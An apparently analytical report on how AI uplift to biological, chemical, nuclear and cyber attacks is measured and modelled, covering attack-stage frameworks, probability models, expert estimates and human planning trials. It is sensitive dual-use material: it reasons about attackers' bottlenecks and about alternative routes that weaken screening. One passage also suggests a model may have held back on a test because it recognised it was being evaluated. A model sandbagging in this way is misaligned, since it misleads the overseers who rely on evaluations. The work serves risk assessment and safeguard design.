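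| Stage | Main barrier | Tests that cover it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Information | Long-form questions on biological threats; ProtocolQA | The best models are at or near the top of the scale |
| Acquisition | Materials and supplier screening | OpenAI's agent tests with biology tools; ProtocolQA | OpenAI's method is unpublished |
| Enhancement | Tacit knowledge | Virology Capabilities Test; sequence-to-function tests; ProtocolQA; TroubleshootingBench | Most tests still leave room for improvement |
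| Formulation | Tacit knowledge | TroubleshootingBench, in part | No agreed test |
| Delivery | Materials and operational skill | None specific to this stage | No agreed test |
| Evasion | Institutions, such as screening and disease surveillance | None listed | No test listed |

Even where tests exist, how much room models have to improve their scores is a weak guide to risk. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the best models score about 52% and human experts about 22%. The test can still distinguish between models, but all the remaining room for improvement is above expert level. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information. Recent progress has been mostly on difficult tasks that should, in theory, be more relevant to real risks.

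A question about a late stage doesn't necessarily test whether a model can help someone complete that stage. GPT-5 reached the top of the scale on OpenAI's long-form questions for all five of OpenAI's stages, including formulation and release, but Anterola and colleagues count those questions as a test of ideation. This is reasonable, because the answers show only what the model knows. The same limit applies to Ackerman and colleagues' questions, about a fifth of which concern weaponisation or delivery. The gap in the table therefore reflects a lack of agreement about what would count as evidence that a model helps someone complete these stages, more than a shortage of questions.

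Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering the whole sequence. Anterola and colleagues list the trials as covering everything from ideation to delivery, but also describe them as limited to laboratory work and say that none of the indicators on their list measures delivery directly. Filling the empty rows of the table with those results would be a mistake.

Ackerman and colleagues leave the details of weaponisation, delivery, attack enhancement and operational security out of the public version of their map because publishing them might help an attacker. This is sensible, but it means most outside researchers can't check the part of the map where independent evidence is weakest.

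The barriers can also change. A stage that now requires hands-on skill may become easier if an AI agent can direct laboratory equipment. Anterola and colleagues argue that such tools are already weakening the physical and practical barriers, but add that none of the work they cite demonstrates a complete weapon. An evaluator who leaves out a stage because AI can't help with it today would need to recheck that assumption as the tools improve.

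### Plots that loop, skip and substitute

Real projects rarely follow a list from beginning to end. The radio builder may have to redo her wiring several times after hearing a hum, and she can skip buying parts she already has. Ackerman and colleagues' expert reviewers said that the process of a biological attack also often loops back and can take several routes, so the researchers called their map a schema instead of a chain. Choices also affect one another, since the choice of agent may determine the target or vice versa.

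This objection is a good reason not to treat a stage list as a timetable, but an evaluator can still use the list to record what an attacker would need to have in place by the end. Labels like those on Ackerman and colleagues' tasks show which work is essential and which depends on the chosen route. Their map includes seven routes to obtaining the starting material, one of which is already having it. Anterola and colleagues also allow for alternative routes at the acquisition and delivery stages, where success by any one route is enough. An evaluator who considered only one route would overestimate the difficulty of those stages.

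To account for repeated stages, a test needs to define the actor's time and money as well as the list of stages. Someone with six months and enough money can repeat a failed stage many times, while someone with a week may get only one attempt. The test should therefore allow as many attempts as the chosen actor has the time and money to make. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues recommend replacing the simple list with an attack tree, a branching diagram that shows how one result can lead to several others. For instance, an attacker can use stolen passwords to begin a later ransomware attack.

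A diagram of attack pathways can include only the routes its makers have thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) praises one developer for publishing its model of chemical and biological risk but objects that it describes only one pathway to harm. More pathways would help, although Ackerman and colleagues accept that even a broad map has this weakness. As far as they know, nobody who worked on their map has ever planned a biological attack, and a real attacker may have stronger reasons to look for an unexpected route.

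## Combining the stages into one estimate of risk

A list of stages shows what an attacker would have to do, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much the model's help at each stage changes the chance of harm. Risk modellers usually estimate a probability for each stage and multiply the probabilities together. Small differences in how they set up this calculation can change the result by a large factor.

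### From attempts to expected harm

Anterola and colleagues start with three quantities for each pathway:

Expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

Suppose people make 20 attempts a year, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each success kills 100 people. The expected harm is 20 deaths a year. This is a long-run average, and in about four years out of five no attempt would succeed. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the other worked examples below.)

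To find a model's contribution, an evaluator does the calculation for each pathway with and without the model, then adds up the differences. The model could raise any of the three terms by leading more people to try, improving each attempt, or making a successful attack more harmful. Anterola and colleagues also scale the result by how easily people can get the model. Public access through a developer's interface counts as 1, and restricted access counts as less. Open weights can count as more than 1 because users can remove the safeguards.

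They worked through the whole calculation for cyberattacks. They started from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, and found that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level.

These figures are much less certain than they look. The starting estimate could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose the values for each pathway to add up to $500 billion, and they cite no source for the access multipliers. They also left out any help AI gives to defenders. The only result they defend strongly is that public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year.

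### Multiplying the stages

An attempt succeeds only if the attacker completes every necessary stage, so the probability of success is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of completing that stage for someone who has completed all the earlier ones. This makes the formula exact, even if people who are skilled at one stage tend to be skilled at others.

Suppose the chances of success are 0.5 for planning, 0.4 for acquisition, 0.1 for production and 0.3 for dissemination. The table shows how different kinds of help from a model change the chance of completing the whole chain.

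| What changes | Calculation | Chance of success | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.006 | – |
| Planning becomes twice as likely to succeed | 1.0 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.012 | 2 times |
| Every stage becomes 1.4 times as likely to succeed | 0.7 × 0.56 × 0.14 × 0.42 | 0.023 | 3.8 times |
| A second, equally good route to dissemination opens | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.51 | 0.010 | 1.7 times |

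Modest help at every stage does more than perfect help with planning alone. An evaluator who tested the stages separately might dismiss each 1.4-fold improvement as minor and miss the nearly fourfold overall increase.

The last row needs a different formula, because an attacker with several routes through a stage fails only if all of them fail:

Chance of completing the stage = 1 − ∏(1 − p)

The symbol ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the routes together. Two routes that each have a 0.3 chance of success give a combined chance of 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.51. This assumes that the attacker can try both and that failing at one doesn't make failure at the other more likely. If both routes depend on a skill the attacker lacks, the second adds much less. Anterola and colleagues use this formula for acquisition and delivery.

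### Why averages mislead

A single average for each stage hides differences in ability between people. Suppose 10% of would-be attackers have a 0.8 chance of completing each of four stages, while the other 90% have a 0.1 chance. The average chance at each stage is 0.17. Multiplying the four averages together gives about 0.0008, or less than one success in 1,000 attempts.

But a skilled attacker completes all four stages with a probability of 0.41. A tenth of the attackers are skilled and the rest almost never succeed, so the true success rate is 0.041, about 49 times the estimate from the averages.

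The mistake was to use 0.17 for every stage, when it is correct only for the first. Nearly half the people who pass the first stage are skilled, so the chance of passing the second is 0.43. The chances at the third and fourth stages are 0.71 and 0.79. Multiplying the four chances gives the correct answer, 0.041.

An estimate of uplift can also be too high for the same reason. Suppose a model gets everyone through the first stage. An evaluator who changes the first figure from 0.17 to 1 and leaves the later ones unchanged would predict a success rate of 0.24. The true rate would be only 0.052, because the later figures describe people who reached those stages without the model, while most of the people it adds are unskilled and fail later. Anterola and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating the stages separately for each tier of actor, though people within a tier still differ.

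Differences in ability also affect who is most likely to carry out an attack. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether actors with few resources, who are far more numerous, pose a greater biological risk than those with great resources. In their model, an actor begins with intent and has to pass each of N steps. The chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve, so it is low for weak actors, rises steeply with power, and levels off for strong actors.

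Sandberg and Nelson found that if an event occurred, a powerful actor would probably be responsible. But as the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source. Suppose, as a simplified example, that one strong actor has a 0.9 chance of completing each step and 1,000 weak actors each have a 0.2 chance. With six steps, the expected number of successes is 0.53 for the strong actor and 0.06 for the weak actors in total. With two steps, these numbers are 0.81 and 40. A model that took over a few steps completely could therefore change which group a developer should worry about most.

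The steps in this example are equally difficult. According to Montague (2023), Sandberg and Nelson noted that one step much harder than the rest might overturn their conclusion about who poses the greatest threat. Montague says they concluded that weak actors make up most of the danger, which fits their result for short chains but not for long ones.

### Estimating cyber risk with experts

The formulas are only as good as the numbers that go into them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, using a six-step method that they describe fully in a companion paper:

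1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk.
2. Build a model of each scenario from the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance of success, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, which gives the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of what AI can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Estimate how the quantities change as the indicators rise.
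6. Combine the estimates and their uncertainty into an overall figure for the scenario.

The fifth step depends heavily on judgement, because a benchmark score doesn't convert directly into a number of successful attacks. For one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, Murray and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss their disagreements, and then estimate again. The nine cybersecurity experts in the study also gave a confidence interval for each quantity.

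The researchers turned each expert's answers into probability distributions and combined them by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a possible value for each quantity and calculates the resulting damage. They pooled the simulations for all nine experts, so the range of results reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreements between experts.

Experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't go above 1. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable models. For the remaining scenarios, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. Where they could compare the two, the simulated estimates of total risk were lower and less uncertain than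 the human ones, which is worrying if nobody repeats the exercise with people.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline. None of the four quantities accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, so an evaluation that measured only the chance of success would have missed much of it. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. One of their two indicators, the Cybench benchmark, also has little room left to measure progress. Anterola and colleagues rejected it for their calculations because the best models already score about 93%.

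### A model of lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a similar model for one biological scenario at GovAI, a non-profit research organisation. In this scenario, up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation make a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The model multiplies six quantities:

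- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
- the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory
- the share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and avoiding detection
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release would cause an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it did

Righetti estimated the first four separately for biologists with laboratory doctorates, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else. He then asked what would happen if an AI model passed two tests. In the first, a controlled laboratory trial would find that the model enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to complete the laboratory work within three months. In the second, expert judges would rate attack plans written with the model's help as satisfactory.

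The table gives his results, with 90% credible intervals in brackets. They assume that nobody adds further safeguards.

| Result | Baseline | With a model that passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus and overcome the obstacles | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
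| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. Most of the extra people are graduates without doctorates, and Righetti assumes that they are much less likely to attempt an attack than doctoral biologists. He also assumes that a capable model would double the rate at which graduates try. Without that assumption, the chance of an epidemic would rise even less.

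The risk model also has to account for correlated skill. Righetti's sources suggested that novices in general have about a 20% chance of overcoming the practical obstacles. He raised this to 50% for those who had already succeeded in the laboratory, since they would probably be unusually able or determined. He left the figure at 50% when he added AI help, even though one of the two tests concerns help with those obstacles. He reasoned that AI would improve people's chances at this stage but would also let less able people reach it, and that the two effects would roughly cancel out. He was right to consider the second effect, but he had no measurement showing that the two were about equal.

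His report is inconsistent about this quantity. It also gives the novices' figure as 26% and 33%, and the results tables label it as the share who would be stopped, although the calculation uses it as the share who succeed. Multiplying the estimates together doesn't exactly reproduce the reported results, because those come from 100,000 simulations.

These problems matter less than the uncertainty in the estimates. Righetti had good data on how many people hold the relevant degrees and how deadly natural epidemics have been, but very little on how many people would attempt an attack. He estimated that number from comparisons, including past attempts to obtain unconventional weapons and the 32 publicly listed plots against American presidents since the Second World War.

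Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) reviewed the model and gave their own numbers. In their median estimates, the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. This is close to Righetti's result, but the reviewers had read his draft and may have anchored on his figures. In an earlier survey, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters answered related questions without seeing his figures, and their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The model is therefore more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for predicting how many people would die.

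### Does one hard stage make other help irrelevant?

People who doubt that AI increases biological risk often argue that better planning won't help an attacker who can't do the laboratory work. Anterola and colleagues accept a cautious version of this argument, saying that even very large gains at the information stages may not raise the chance of success by much while the physical stages remain very difficult.

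This is true if the hard stage is close to impossible, because the whole chain can never be more likely to succeed than its hardest stage. If production has a one-in-a-million chance of success, an attacker with perfect help at every other stage still has at most a one-in-a-million chance overall. Help also has little effect at stages that were already easy. A model can raise a 0.9 chance of success by a factor of at most about 1.1, whereas it could in principle raise a 0.1 chance by a factor of 10.

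Between these extremes, the argument does not always hold. In the first worked example, production was the bottleneck, with a 0.1 chance of success. Perfect help with the other three stages would raise the overall chance of success from 0.006 to 0.1, a nearly 17-fold increase, without making production any easier. Whether such an increase matters depends on the number of attempts and the harm from each success. Even a very small chance for one attacker could matter if a success would kill millions.

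Anterola and colleagues' own formula does not support their claim that gains at the information stages would leave the chance of success unchanged. They describe those stages as saturated because models score near the top of the tests, but users can still gain a lot from a model that reaches the top score. The more often attackers would have managed a stage without the model, the less they can gain from it.

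A hard stage also gives less protection if the attacker can go around it. If a second route to production became available with a 0.3 chance of success, the chance of passing that stage would rise from 0.1 to 0.37, and the whole chain would become almost four times as likely to succeed. A model might therefore matter most by pointing out an easier route, and a test of how well it helps with the original route wouldn't measure that.

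Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Five independent tries at production would raise the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.41. Tries are rarely independent, though, since someone may keep making the same mistake or may learn from it. Attackers also give up. Righetti estimates that 32% of those willing to spend a month on such a project would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. Experts in his survey put a graduate's chance of completing the laboratory work at 0.8% after three months and 7% after a year, so most of the expected successes came from the few who persisted. A model that kept people working or helped them learn faster could make production less of a bottleneck without making the work technically easier.

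The overall risk also depends on how many people try. If each attempt has a 0.006 chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 45% chance of producing at least one success. Righetti found that raising only graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, left expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only the share of graduates who try each year, to one in a million, left expected deaths below 33,000 a year. Raising both took the figure above 100,000. Other bottlenecks limited the effect of each change alone, but the effects multiplied when the changes were combined.

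Correlated skill weakens the bottleneck argument when several stages are hard. Someone who gets through one stage is more likely to get through the next, so a series of hard stages offers less protection than the average success rates suggest. But correlated skill strengthens the argument when a model helps only with an early stage, because many of the people it helps will fail later. In the example with skilled and unskilled attackers, getting everyone through the first stage raised the overall success rate only from 0.041 to 0.052.

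An evaluator who relies on a bottleneck therefore needs evidence that the stage is still hard for the actor in question, that there is no easier way around it, and that the actor can't keep trying until they succeed. Evidence that most beginners fail on their first attempt isn't enough.

### Where a safeguard matters most

The same calculation can show where to put a safeguard. In a simple chain, halving the chance of completing any one stage halves the overall chance of success, wherever that stage falls. The best place for a safeguard therefore depends on how far it can lower the chance of completing a stage, which actors it stops, and whether they have another route.

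DNA-synthesis screening, for example, acts at the acquisition stage. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. These checks work regardless of which AI model the customer used, so they can stop someone whose open-weight model has no safeguards.

Suppose an attacker has two routes through the acquisition stage, each with a 0.3 chance of success. Screening that cut one route's chance to 0.03 would lower the chance of completing the stage from 0.51 to 0.32, a reduction of about 37%. If there were only one route, the same screening would reduce the chance by 90%, so an evaluator who modelled only the screened route would greatly overestimate the benefit. Closing the second route might help more than making the screening stricter.

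Righetti includes screening among the practical obstacles and rates obtaining hazardous material as the hardest of them. When he wrote, governments had issued screening guidance, but it wasn't legally binding and companies applied it unevenly. In his survey, the median expert thought about 10% of graduates could get the material if screening wasn't mandatory, though a large cluster of experts gave much higher figures. He says better and mandatory screening could change his estimate, but he doesn't calculate by how much.

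Righetti's figures imply, as a rough calculation, that safeguards would have to stop about six in seven of the attempts that would otherwise succeed to bring the annual chance of an epidemic back from 1.05% to the baseline of 0.15%. In one simple check, he treated the practical obstacles as four independent steps and gave attackers a 70% chance at each. Screening alone could then restore the baseline if it lowered the chance at its own step from 70% to 10%. That would be hard to achieve even if screening affected everyone equally, and the calculation doesn't account for other routes.

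Righetti expects doctoral biologists to get past suppliers' screening more often than less qualified people, because they can give a more credible reason for an order. Screening might therefore do most to stop less qualified people, the group that his AI scenario adds. But some of that benefit would disappear if a model also helped them get past the checks. To include these differences, a modeller has to give screening a separate probability for each group instead of combining it with the other obstacles. Realistic tests of suppliers' screening would provide some of the missing numbers.

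### Why biology has no numerical floor

Anterola and colleagues wanted to find a minimum level of capability at which every developer would have to add protections. For cyberattacks, they proposed a completion rate reliably above zero on a standard test covering a whole attack. When they applied the same method to biology, they concluded that the evidence couldn't support a number.

The main difficulty is that nobody can observe any of the three terms in the equation. Sophisticated biological attacks almost never happen, nobody has a success rate for the full chain, and the casualty figures are hypothetical. Cyber modellers can check their estimates against records of breaches and software flaws. Biosecurity experts can make their estimates more carefully and state their uncertainty, but they have no past outcomes to use as a check. Anterola and colleagues therefore gave no values for attempts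 or harm and concentrated on the chance of success.

A usable estimate of overall risk would need experts to judge every stage against a clear baseline, using a method that several companies accept. No published study of biological risk does all of this. RAND's study of attack plans had a comparison group but scored each plan as a whole. Anthropic's expert trials cover more of the stages, but other researchers can't repeat them. Murray and colleagues estimated success stage by stage, but only for cyberattacks.

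The available measurements don't show a clear trend. In Anthropic's trials, experts using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and the figures had no confidence intervals, so the changes could be noise. The newer model might also have held back because it recognised that it was being tested.

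They describe what a floor might look like but do not set one. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage, and a simulation would combine their answers. The floor would apply if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a level set in advance. If that level were a doubling of the chance of success, at least one simulated case in ten would have to show a doubling or more. This is cautious, but a panel that disagreed widely could trigger the floor even if its central estimate showed little uplift.

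Anterola and colleagues would also require the uplift to be concentrated at acquisition, formulation and delivery, where they think the real barriers are. Under that condition, a high score on a knowledge test would not trigger the floor by itself. But the condition could also exclude a model that gave moderate help at every stage, even though the combined effect might be larger than that of a doubling at one hard stage.

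Anterola and colleagues leave two assumptions open: whether experts' estimates can capture the links between stages, and whether attackers have enough alternative routes at acquisition and delivery to weaken the barriers there. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under the EU's AI Act, and Anterola and colleagues hope it will produce a standard way to collect the missing estimates. They want the expert panels to include specialists in biological weapons and people who work on biological defence, because experts can't judge how well the barriers would hold just from knowing what a model can do.

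## Trials in which people plan an attack on paper

Planning trials, in which experts grade written attack plans, can supply some of the missing estimates of how much a model helps at each stage. Nobody carries out the plans, so a trial can include stages that researchers could never let people attempt, but the result is always an expert's opinion of a written plan.

### How a planning trial works

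The organisers recruit people who resemble the actor they are worried about, then randomly assign them to work with or without the model. If participants could choose, people who already used AI well would probably pick the group with the model, and the comparison would partly measure their skill. Everyone gets the same amount of time and the same scenario, which sets out the attacker's aims, target and budget.

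The graders shouldn't know which group wrote a plan, because someone who expects AI to be dangerous might give its users higher marks. But a plan can reveal its origin. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had staff check every plan and delete phrases such as "the LLM told me" before the graders saw it.

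Graders often score each stage and then the whole plan. If a plan has a hopeless production stage but a sensible approach to dissemination, a grader who marks down dissemination because there would be nothing to release counts the production mistake twice. Gupta and colleagues therefore told their graders to judge each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded. This gives the conditional probabilities that a risk model multiplies together. Only the scores for the whole plan reflected every weakness.

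### The first trials

RAND ran one of the earliest planning trials, described in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Fifteen teams, most with three members, played attackers who wanted to use a biological weapon. The main comparison covered 12 of the teams, three in each of four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each group of three, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023, which the report calls LLM A and LLM B. Teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person.

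Eight experts, half in biology and half in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They used the Delphi method, with a two-day discussion between the two rounds of scoring. Mouton and colleagues combined each plan's biological and operational scores using a geometric mean, the square root of their product. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives a geometric mean of 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88. The lower figure makes sense because a well-planned operation can't make up for a weapon that wouldn't work.

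The teams with a model averaged 3.30, and the teams without one averaged 3.52. If the models had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). LLM A's users scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams and LLM B's users scored 0.56 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. No plan reached the range the experts considered satisfactory.

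That result is limited evidence of safety, because the trial couldn't rule out moderate help from a model. A rough calculation from the published statistics gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better, and a gain of 0.8 would be more than a fifth of the internet-only average. In one scenario, both teams with models beat the internet-only team, but that team had used the first page of its plan to dispute the scenario. Each scenario had only one internet-only team, so there is no way to tell whether the gap came from the models or from that team's reluctance.

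Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up mattered more than its access to a model. They had added three teams with unusual backgrounds, all with access to a model. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI, and their plans ranked last and third from last among the 15. The third team had a lot of experience with language models and wrote the highest-scoring plan, at 5.24. But its biology score came mainly from its members' careful reading of the academic literature. The experts also didn't hold a formal discussion of this plan, a step that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

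LLM A's safeguards made it refuse so many detailed questions that its users went back to search engines. The trial therefore also provides little evidence about people using a model without safeguards.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a larger trial, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Some participants used a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons.

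Such a correction is necessary because the more outcomes a trial measures, the more likely it is that at least one will appear significant by chance. If a model had no effect on 20 independent outcomes, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance test. The common Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 outcomes would have to pass a 0.25% test. This reduces false positives but makes real effects harder to detect.

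Gupta and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2024 trial of Claude 3, with 30 experts, also found no significant uplift. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND's study and a similar one were too limited to be conclusive. He thought the studies were more useful as a guide to designing better research.

### Anthropic's later trials

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials of the company's Claude 4 models. Participants had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude without its safeguards. Participants with Claude, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher, and their plans contained far fewer mistakes serious enough to make the plan fail. The Future of Life Institute's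 *Human uplift trials* (2025) adds that each group had eight to ten people, whom Anthropic hired through the contractors Sepal AI and Mercor, and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

Gupta and colleagues found that participants with access to Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. (The figure of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 in the previous section comes from a separate trial with experts.) Anthropic contrasted its results with RAND's and said that newer models were showing clearer warning signs. Better models are a likely reason for the difference, but Anthropic also removed the safeguards, whereas RAND's teams had to work around refusals, and it gave participants two days instead of seven weeks. A short deadline may favour a model that finds information quickly, because the control group has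 less time to catch up.

In 2026, as part of its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave a harder task to biologists who had doctorate-level training but no expertise in biological weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write complete instructions for a difficult virology procedure that other scientists had already published. Graders used a 96-point rubric and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

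The 12 people using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 people using Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 notable. On the points scale, people using Mythos Preview averaged 0.64 of the maximum, compared with 0.37 for people with only the internet, an improvement Anthropic reported as significant. But nobody produced a complete set of instructions, and even the best attempt contained two critical failures.

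The failure count shows more clearly what was still missing than the score of 0.64, which could suggest that participants were nearly two-thirds of the way to success. Someone following the instructions would have had to find and correct every critical mistake. An average can also hide an exceptional participant, since in a larger group a few people might avoid every critical failure even if the average stayed well above Anthropic's level.

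The ratio between groups can also mislead. The scores of 0.64 and 0.37 give a ratio of about 1.7, which is lower than the 1.97 that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5. This makes the newer model look less helpful, even though its users averaged fewer critical failures (4.3, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.5's users). The ratio depends on how well the control group does, and Anthropic used a different control group for each trial, with only six people in the later group. The earlier participants also had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours.

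Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the same task five times without a human. Those attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the biologists who used the model, and the attempts' scores fell between the middle and the 83rd percentile of the human group. The biologists may therefore have added little to what the model could write alone, and a grader may be judging the model's work more than the person's.

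In another trial, ten biologists with similar training used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Anthropic would have considered it notable if even one person produced a plan that was both credible and substantially better because of the model. The graders found no such plan and noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it. Anthropic describes no control group for this trial, so the graders had to judge how much the model contributed.

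Small samples become a bigger problem as models approach a threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the human evaluations behind Anthropic's judgement on that model may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

### Amazon's trial of four kinds of weapon

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the research company Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger trial and published it in July 2026. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tested an unreleased model. They invited more than 7,000 people, checked the backgrounds of over 2,000 who registered, and ended up with 527 participants. (The group sizes in their results table add up to 531, which they don't explain.)

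Gupta and colleagues defined novices by their level of training. For the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, participants had to have passed at least one relevant college-level course but could not have completed a degree in the field. The researchers excluded people with no training because they thought such people couldn't act on a model's instructions. The nuclear scenario had no minimum and allowed at most two courses in nuclear science.

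They excluded more experienced people partly because they thought including them would inflate the measured uplift. A control group should prevent that, since experienced people in both groups would bring the same knowledge. Their better reason was that developers' thresholds mostly concern people who couldn't pose a serious threat without the model. But the trial can't measure how much the model would help a trained biologist, and in OpenAI's trial the experts appeared to gain more than the students.

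In three of the scenarios, a lone attacker with $7,500 wanted to harm at least 100 people at a public event. In the nuclear scenario, a smuggler with $75,000 had to obtain weapons material and move it across a border, but did not have to build a weapon. Gupta and colleagues chose the weapon and the target in advance. This made the plans easier to compare, but meant the trial couldn't show whether a model would lead someone to a more dangerous choice.

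The participants worked in three groups:

- A control group planned for six hours with a search engine.
- A second group planned for six hours with the model.
- A crossover group planned for six hours with a search engine, then spent another four hours revising the same plans with the model.

Gupta and colleagues could therefore measure two kinds of help. They measured generative uplift, which is help with writing a plan from scratch, by comparing the second group's plans with all the plans from the search-engine sessions. They measured revisionist uplift, which is help with improving an existing plan, by comparing the crossover group's plans before and after revision.

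The measure of revisionist uplift has a serious weakness, because nobody revised a plan without the model. Most people could improve a plan in four more hours with a search engine alone. The before-and-after difference therefore combines the effect of the model with the effect of extra time. A fourth group that revised with only a search engine would have separated the two effects.

Sixty-seven experts graded the plans. At least two technical experts and two operational experts reviewed each one, and more joined when the scores differed widely. The technical experts judged whether the science was accurate and complete, and the operational experts judged matters such as whether the attacker would be caught. Both groups estimated the chance that the whole plan would deliver the weapon and, except in the nuclear scenario, cause the intended harm.

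Uplift counted as "material" if the model improved at least one measure by an amount that was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and was at least 10% of the measure's scale, such as ten percentage points on an estimate of the chance of success. Both conditions applied to generative and revisionist uplift. Requiring both is sensible because a difference in a large trial can be statistically significant but too small to matter, while a small trial can produce a large difference by luck.

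The table gives the main results. Its last two columns show the technical experts' average estimate of the chance that a plan would deliver the weapon or, in the nuclear scenario, the material.

| Type of weapon | Plans written or revised with the model | Rated expert level or better | Material uplift | Chance of delivery, written from scratch with the model | Chance of delivery, revised with the model |
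|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | No | 12% | 11% |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | No | 7% | 7% |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | Yes | 28% | 17% |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | No | 8% | 9% |

The chemical results show that expert-level instruction does not always produce uplift. Experts rated 69% of the chemical plans as containing instruction at or above the level of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, but the model gave no material uplift. Gupta and colleagues applied this rating only to plans that people had written or revised with the model, so it has no baseline. Participants might have found equally good instruction through a search engine, or failed to use what the model told them. All four domains easily passed the study's 10% threshold for expert-level ratings, so the threshold did not distinguish between them.

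The radiological result is less certain than the table suggests. The rule requires material uplift both from scratch (generative) and in revision (revisionist), but Gupta and colleagues mention only significant generative uplift when they describe the radiological findings. Without revisionist uplift, the domain wouldn't meet the rule as they wrote it. Elsewhere they describe the result as only slightly above the threshold.

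The technical experts also gave radiological plans a better chance of delivery when people used the model from the start than when they added it later, even though the crossover group spent four more hours on its plans. People may be reluctant to abandon a weak plan once they have written it. That explanation is a guess, because the operational experts leaned the other way (21% for plans written with the model from the start and 28% for revised ones) and only 35 people in this domain used the model from the start.

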